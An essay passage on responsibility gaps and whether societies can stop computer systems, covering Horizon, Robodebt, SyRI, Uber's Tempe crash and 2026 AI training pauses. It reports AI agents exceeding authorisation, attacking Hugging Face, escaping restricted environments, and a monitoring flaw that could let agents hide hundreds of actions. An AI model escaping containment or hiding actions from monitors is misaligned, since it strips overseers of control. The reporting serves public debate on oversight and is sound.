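Another reply is that a machine's unpredictability doesn't excuse anyone. Nyholm gives the example of a dangerous device that works at random. If you switch it on knowing that you can't control it, you are responsible for the harm it does. On this view, control over *whether* to use a machine can be enough for blame, which contradicts Matthias's first step. The tracing condition uses the same idea. The reply seems right about the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, since people at OpenAI had chosen to run them without the usual safeguards.

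Matthias anticipated the point in his footnotes. He conceded that a lift manufacturer might be to blame for selling the lifts without a proper warning, but doubted that a safer kind would always be available. He added that society accepts the risk of the cancer program because it expects the benefits to be greater.

The cancer program is the harder case for his critics. Suppose a rural clinic uses it on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer. It detects nearly all of those cancers but also wrongly diagnoses cancer in 45 healthy people. If nobody would have been diagnosed otherwise, the clinic was right to use the program, and its staff did nothing blameworthy. The 45 people still suffered, some of them badly, and there may be nobody to blame.

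So a gap in responsibility remains where people took a reasonable risk with a machine and it turned out badly for someone. Such gaps are familiar, though. Matthias himself mentions a NASA technician whose remote-controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars because radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. The clinic still owes its 45 patients a second test and perhaps compensation.

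People do not always regret their lack of control over machines. In "Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour" (2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues asked participants to report die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. Others delegated the task to a machine by setting a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, without having to tell it to lie. Only 12 to 16 per cent of them stayed honest. The stakes were small, but the result suggests that people sometimes give vague instructions because it lets them benefit from misconduct they would not commit in person. Someone who does this cannot use the machine's unpredictability as an excuse.

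### Whether there is a gap at all

Daniel Tigard goes further in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021). He thinks Matthias treats responsibility as a single thing that people either have or lack, when it includes several practices. We may treat an action as a sign of someone's character, ask the person to justify it, or demand that they make amends. If one of these does not fit a case, another may. Tigard also thinks some of these practices can extend to machines. For example, people can demand an explanation from a system, and correct or restrict it if it performs badly. This challenges the third step of Matthias's argument as well as the first.

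His argument is persuasive when applied to people. The lift manufacturer may not deserve blame for the lost deal, but the company can still ask it to explain what happened and to change the settings. He is less convincing when he extends these practices to machines. A widow whose husband died because of a faulty model would probably be glad to hear that engineers had retrained it, but she would think of this as a repair and still want to know who had approved the model.

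Whether there is a responsibility gap depends partly on which kind of responsibility is meant. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain to others what they did, no official who can justify a decision to the public, or nobody who sees it as their job to prevent harm. The director of a benefits agency could deserve blame for buying a bad model, but punishing the director would not help a claimant if no one could tell him why the model rejected his claim.

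"Unravelling Responsibility for AI" (2025), by Zoe Porter and colleagues, offers a practical method for such cases, which is to ask who is responsible, for which event, and in what sense. Someone may be responsible because they caused the event, because it was part of their job, because the law makes them liable, or because they are morally at fault. The paper applies this method to an imaginary collision between a crewless ship and a crewed one. Applied to the first accident in Tyler, it would show that the operator helped to cause the overdose but was not at fault, since she had no way of knowing what "Malfunction 54" meant. The method makes it harder to conclude that she is to blame just because she pressed the key, but it does not settle who is at fault.

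*Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, also rejects the view that a self-driving car's victim can never fairly hold anyone responsible. It argues that AI systems do not necessarily create a responsibility gap. This claim is more cautious than Tigard's and, given cases like the rural clinic, probably better.

### Gaps that might be welcome

John Danaher accepts Matthias's conclusion for some cases but asks whether it is always bad. "Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps" (2022) discusses decisions in which every option wrongs or fails somebody. For example, a hospital may have one ventilator and two patients with equally good claims to it. The doctor who chooses has to live with the other patient's death, although she did nothing wrong. People cope with such choices by pretending they are not tragic, by leaving them to someone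 else, or by making them and bearing the burden. Leaving them to another person only moves the burden, but a machine would not suffer from it, so delegating to one could spare people pointless guilt.

Delegating a tragic choice to a computer works only if nobody then insists on finding a person to blame, so Danaher thinks we should welcome some gaps in responsibility. He recognizes that delegation has drawbacks and limits his claim to some decisions. But someone still has to decide that two patients' claims are equal. If the hospital's program ranks patients by expected years of life, people chose that criterion, and older patients may want to dispute it. Officials would also have a reason to call a choice tragic when it was merely unpopular. A minister who cut the number of ventilators should not be able to shift responsibility for the consequences to a program.

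Nyholm summarises Danaher's earlier warning of a *retribution gap*. When a robot hurts someone, people want to punish somebody, but there may be no suitable person. Some philosophers have proposed that all users of self-driving cars share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance. If a million owners faced 50 million pounds of claims a year, each would pay 50 pounds. This would compensate the victims, but Nyholm suspects that many people would find it insufficient because it punishes nobody.

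### The moral crumple zone

People who want someone to punish may blame whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of the same name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human operator may have had very little control but still absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

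One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that height, made serious errors. Accounts that mention only those errors leave out the airlines and manufacturers who had arranged for pilots to take over only in the conditions for which they were least prepared.

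An accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 closely fits Elish's description. An Uber test car was driving itself when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. American investigators found that the car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, had not designed the system to alert the person behind the wheel, and had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down at her phone before the crash. The investigators named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing one.

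Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was at fault, because watching the road was her whole job. But Uber's managers had given that job to one person on a long and mostly uneventful drive, when automation bias was already a well-known danger. Treating Vasquez as the crumple zone hid other people's responsibility, but they were still responsible.

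Nyholm's account could shift blame onto the person at the controls, the same risk Green saw in oversight rules. Nyholm's own questions guard against this if people ask all of them, including who understood the machine and who could change it.

### The Post Office Horizon case

Vasquez's car had hit someone, but courts in Britain convicted people of crimes that often had not happened, because a computer showed that money was missing.

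From 1999 the Post Office installed an accounting system called Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied and maintained, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches. If Horizon showed less cash or stock than there should have been, the Post Office expected them to make up the difference, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Some of the shortfalls existed only in the software. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a High Court judge examined a series of bugs. One appeared in 2015, when a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a delivery of £8,000. The screen seemed to freeze, so she pressed the key again, and the system recorded the delivery four times, which made her branch appear to be £24,000 short.

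Horizon did not learn, and engineers with access to its records could trace what it had done, so Matthias's argument does not apply. The courts' treatment of computer evidence was a large part of the problem. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that rule, and courts went back to presuming that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence otherwise. Subpostmasters could rarely produce such evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs.

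The presumption also rests on a mistake about probability. Imagine 10,000 branches that each draw up accounts twelve times a year, using software that gets 99.99 per cent of them right. That leaves 12 false shortfalls among 120,000 accounts. If theft and carelessness cause another 36, then 12 of the 48 shortfalls, or a quarter, are computer errors. A court that convicted everyone with a shortfall because the software is so reliable would be wrong a quarter of the time. The court needs to know how likely the computer is to be wrong *given that it shows a shortfall*, which can't be worked out from its general record alone.

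Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. He put the number of people convicted at about 1,000. He found that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives as a result of the false shortfalls, and at least 59 had contemplated suicide. About 10,000 people were then eligible for compensation. He also concluded that some employees of the Post Office and Fujitsu knew, or should have known, that the original system could produce errors, while the Post Office kept insisting that its data were accurate.

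Subpostmasters who rang for help were often told that nobody else was having trouble, much as AECL had assured hospitals that there had been no other accidents. In both cases users could not compare their experience with anyone else's, and the organisation that could do so denied that others had had problems. Hospitals at least had physicists, and Hager could experiment on his own machine, but a subpostmaster accused of theft was usually locked out of the branch.

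Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024. The presumption remained in force, and in January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to replace it. A court could avoid repeating these convictions by requiring the party relying on a computer's records to disclose the known faults and error logs before the defendant has to prove anything. The court would not need to understand programming to do this.

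## Whether societies can stop or redirect computer systems they depend on

Parliament cleared most of the convicted subpostmasters, but the Post Office was still running Horizon more than five years after the High Court examined its bugs, because branches had to do their accounts every day and no replacement was ready. People may be unable to remove a system they depend on even when they know that it is faulty and who is to blame.

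Showing that computer systems have escaped collective control requires cases in which people knew about a system's harm and those with the authority to end it wanted to but failed. A list of harmful systems that are still running is not enough, because a government may keep one that most voters want or have never heard of. Cases in which officials succeeded count against the claim, though less so if success took many years or if officials soon did much the same thing with another program. Ellul's theory is compatible with either result, so this test works only for more definite versions of the claim.

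What people are trying to stop also matters. A city that objects to face recognition could switch off the system its police use. It could forbid all its agencies to use face recognition, but someone would have to enforce the rule when an agency adopts a similar program under a different name. Or it could try to slow the development of face recognition itself, which would need the cooperation of companies and governments that compete with one another. A society that can easily switch off a single system may still be unable to slow the development of the technology.

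### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The social control of technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known explanation of why societies act late. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time people see the need, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. His example was the car. In 1908 a legislature could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. By the time everyone could see it, many people lived in places they could only reach by driving.

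The two halves of the dilemma have a common cause. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, expand it and build it into their social and economic lives. These same steps make the technology hard to remove.

Software can be hard to remove once other programs depend on it, even though a programmer can alter a program in minutes and send the new version to every user overnight. For decades, programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1999 became 99. Any of them could have changed a single program in an afternoon, but by the 1990s banks, airlines and governments had thousands of programs that exchanged dates in this form, and changing one on its own could break the others. The repairs took years and cost a great deal, but they mostly succeeded, perhaps because nobody could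 dispute the deadline.

People come to depend on software as well. The imaginary council with the housing database could add a field for domestic violence next week. But if it wanted to abandon the points, it might find that none of its staff had ever ranked applicants without them, and that the finance office used them to forecast rents.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could later reverse or correct. He did not think better predictions would solve the problem. A council following his advice might keep its data in a format that other programs can read, have a few caseworkers practise deciding cases by hand, and set an end date for the system so that councillors have to vote to renew it. These measures cost money every year and look wasteful until the council needs them. A company with cheaper rivals will be tempted to do without them.

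### Robodebt

Australia had a worse failure with a different system before the software that unlawfully cancelled benefits. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by a government regulator, explains that the Department of Human Services designed the Robodebt scheme to recover overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year from welfare recipients. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging.

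A claimant's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight. The Robodebt scheme spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving payments. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, the difference became the basis of a debt.

Suppose a student claims benefits for the first 13 fortnights of the year, earns nothing and truthfully reports nothing. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights, or 26,000 dollars in all. Averaging divides this by 26 and gives her an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. To keep the sums simple, say that the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 200. Then

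benefit due, according to the average = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = 100 dollars

On this calculation she was overpaid 400 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, so she gets a demand for 5,200 dollars, although she owes nothing. The yearly total and the division were both correct, but the method works only for people whose earnings hardly change. Peter Whiteford, who studied the data for the later inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students and people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings.

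*Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee's report, estimates that the Robodebt scheme issued 1.73 billion dollars in illegitimate debts to about 433,000 people, an average of roughly 4,000 dollars each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost 752 million dollars, often through private debt collectors.

The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, though he remembers thinking that officials could not possibly have used it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that several oversight agencies held inquiries and that a tribunal ruled against the use of averaging in many cases. But each tribunal decision settled only one person's debt, and the department kept sending letters to other people.

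In November 2019, nearly three years after the criticism became intense, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. That month it also conceded in the Federal Court that the debt of one claimant, Deanna Amato, was unlawful. In 2020, according to the summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government settled a class action and reduced all debts based wholly or partly on averaging to zero.

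Collingridge's dilemma does not explain this delay, because the fault was easy to find and the scheme was easy to stop. Anyone could find the fault with a calculator and a few payslips, and Catherine Holmes, who headed the later inquiry, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in a preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. Benefits would still have reached claimants if the department had stopped sending false demands. But the government had come to depend on the money, which it had already counted in its budgets. The people who could end the scheme did not want to, so the case is better evidence of whom officials listened to than of technology being hard to control.

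### SyRI

Officials at the Dutch social affairs ministry devised SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) in 2014. It combined records from several public bodies to look for signs of fraud. DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020) reports that four local authorities used it to draw up lists of suspects.

Civil liberties groups took the state to court. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court held that the law behind SyRI did not comply with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). It objected in part that outsiders could not check how the system picked people out. The ruling gave legal force to a demand close to Danaher's, that citizens be able to dispute the factors a government uses against them.

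Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, welcomed the ruling in a statement carried by Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020). He said the court had ordered an immediate halt to a tool aimed at poor neighbourhoods, one of the first times a court anywhere had stopped such a system.

The judges in The Hague ruled on the legislation, so one case ended SyRI everywhere. Australian claimants had been winning cases for years, but the tribunals that heard them could only cancel each claimant's own debts. A country may offer many ways to correct individual decisions without offering a good way to challenge the program that makes them.

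### Late control

The Netherlands and Australia each stopped a system, which shows that it can be done. But by then SyRI had existed for about six years, and Robodebt had sent false debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people. Wiener compared how fast a machine acts with how fast people can respond, and his comparison applies here in years rather than seconds. The Australian public understood the problem by 2017, and nearly all the remaining time was spent getting the government to act. Refunds came too late for anyone who had already gone without food to pay a debt collector.

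After Robodebt ended, the government continued to enforce welfare law through software that nobody regularly checked against the law. It set up the royal commission in August 2022, four months after the other benefit program had begun cancelling payments unlawfully. Those cancellations continued for a year after the commission reported in July 2023. The Dutch ruling was also limited to a particular law and did not cover every attempt to find fraud by combining records.

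Robodebt and SyRI are weak tests of whether a society can stop a system it depends on, because each was an addition to a welfare system that could run without it. If a court had found a similar fault in the program that pays benefits, it could hardly have ordered an immediate halt without cutting off millions of people. The program would have had to keep running while someone repaired or replaced it, which is roughly what happened with Horizon. Societies usually have to redirect systems of this kind rather than stop them, and that takes longer.

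### The pauses of 2026

Slowing a whole line of development is harder still, and the best recent evidence comes from the companies that build the most advanced AI. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for models it meant to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* adds that OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold. In September the company again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The pauses were prompted by incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what their developers had authorised, sometimes by breaking out of a restricted environment.

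In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, called for the whole AI industry to slow down. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He was particularly worried that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors.

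Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He wrote that models were then too weak to show the dangers researchers needed to study, so it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra time. He compared studying those models to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. Amodei thinks this problem no longer applies, because current models can deceive people and attack computers, which gives researchers something to study. If he is right, the remaining question is whether it is already too late to slow down.

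On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was still "both infeasible and undesirable", but he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company was moving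 more than 100 employees to safety and security work.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It argues for limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people, but insists that companies must keep building smarter AI.

### Whether the restraint was real

Outsiders find it hard to tell how much the companies gave up. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including two new models ten days before its shares went on sale in November. The shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

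The same critic supplies the best evidence that the delay happened. In October, Anthropic told prospective investors in a document that it had put off training a new model for more than a month, and it listed the delay among the risks to its business. A false statement in that document would carry legal risk.

The delay was only partial, however. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued at Anthropic and would make up some of the lost time. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds large models, endorsed Amodei's September essay but thought research was unlikely to slow. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That would protect people from misuse of a released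 model, but not from agents that escape during testing.

OpenAI's 11-day pause was short, but the company seems to have used it well. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and its engineers fixed the previously unknown flaws that the agents found. In October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this. Embedded evaluators would help if they could inspect the repairs and were free to publish what they found.

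### How much one company can slow

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose the leading company would reach some dangerous capability on 1 June and its closest rival would reach it 13 weeks later. If the leader pauses for six weeks, it gives up nearly half its lead, and the world gets six more weeks to prepare. If the leader pauses for 20 weeks, the world gets only 13, because the rival arrives first. A pause by the rival alone gains no time at all. If the other companies carry on as before, then

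delay before anyone has the capability = the pause or the leader's lead, whichever is shorter

A company can therefore have complete control over its own training but very little over the pace of the industry. If both companies pause for six weeks, the leader keeps its 13-week lead and the world still gets six extra weeks. This is why a company reluctant to slow down alone might want a law that slows everyone.

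Some of the other companies did not slow down in 2026. PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI's August pause with Meta's acceleration. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind said its Gemini models had progressed because AI was helping to improve itself. Anthropic's strategy also adds to the pressure. Amodei hopes that rivals will copy its safety practices and thinks this works best if Anthropic is ahead, but he concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade-off, because rivals are drawn into racing on capabilities as well as safety, and the safety practices they copy are still inadequate.

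Still, two leading companies held back work they could have done, even though they were in an expensive race and no law required them to hold back. This counts against the view that competition leaves companies no choice, but it is much weaker evidence that they would hold back for a year, or when they were about to lose.

### Governments that would rather not

A government could impose the same wait on every company in its territory. Amodei asked Congress to do something like this. According to Tech Trenches, the proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to build the next one. But in September President Trump had already rejected a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and reports that the Chinese side dismissed Amodei's plan as a "Cold War playbook".

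The White House did accept some measures, backing a voluntary accord that favoured embedded evaluators and setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. It also has power over the companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes how the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic in June to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. A state that can do this can also order a delay. The American refusal is a political decision, so by the test at the start of this section it doesn't show that AI has escaped control.

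Opponents of Amodei's law have reasons besides the race with China. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic of trying to use regulation against its competitors. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, he said that its lobbyists wanted the rules to cover any model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. The newspaper says today's leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, so the rules would also cover start-ups that cannot afford lawyers and auditors. If Sacks is right about the lobbyists, that is a good reason to raise the threshold, but not to reject a speed limit for the largest companies.

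In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI's dangers worse, but argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable because regulation changes what companies find profitable. He objects to letting the industry police itself, especially when the company that is winning suggests it. This is a better answer to Amodei than calling him insincere, because a legislature can adopt a good rule proposed by someone with a selfish motive, as long as somebody else writes the details and enforces them.

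Countries face the same limit as companies. An American law could delay a dangerous capability by no more than the lead American companies have over foreign ones, unless other governments joined in. Dafoe's point about military competition matters most here. Anthropic said in June that a pause would hold only if the leading developers took part and could show that they had really slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic pointed to the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Verifying a pause would be much harder than counting missiles, though, because it is difficult to see from outside what a data centre is computing.
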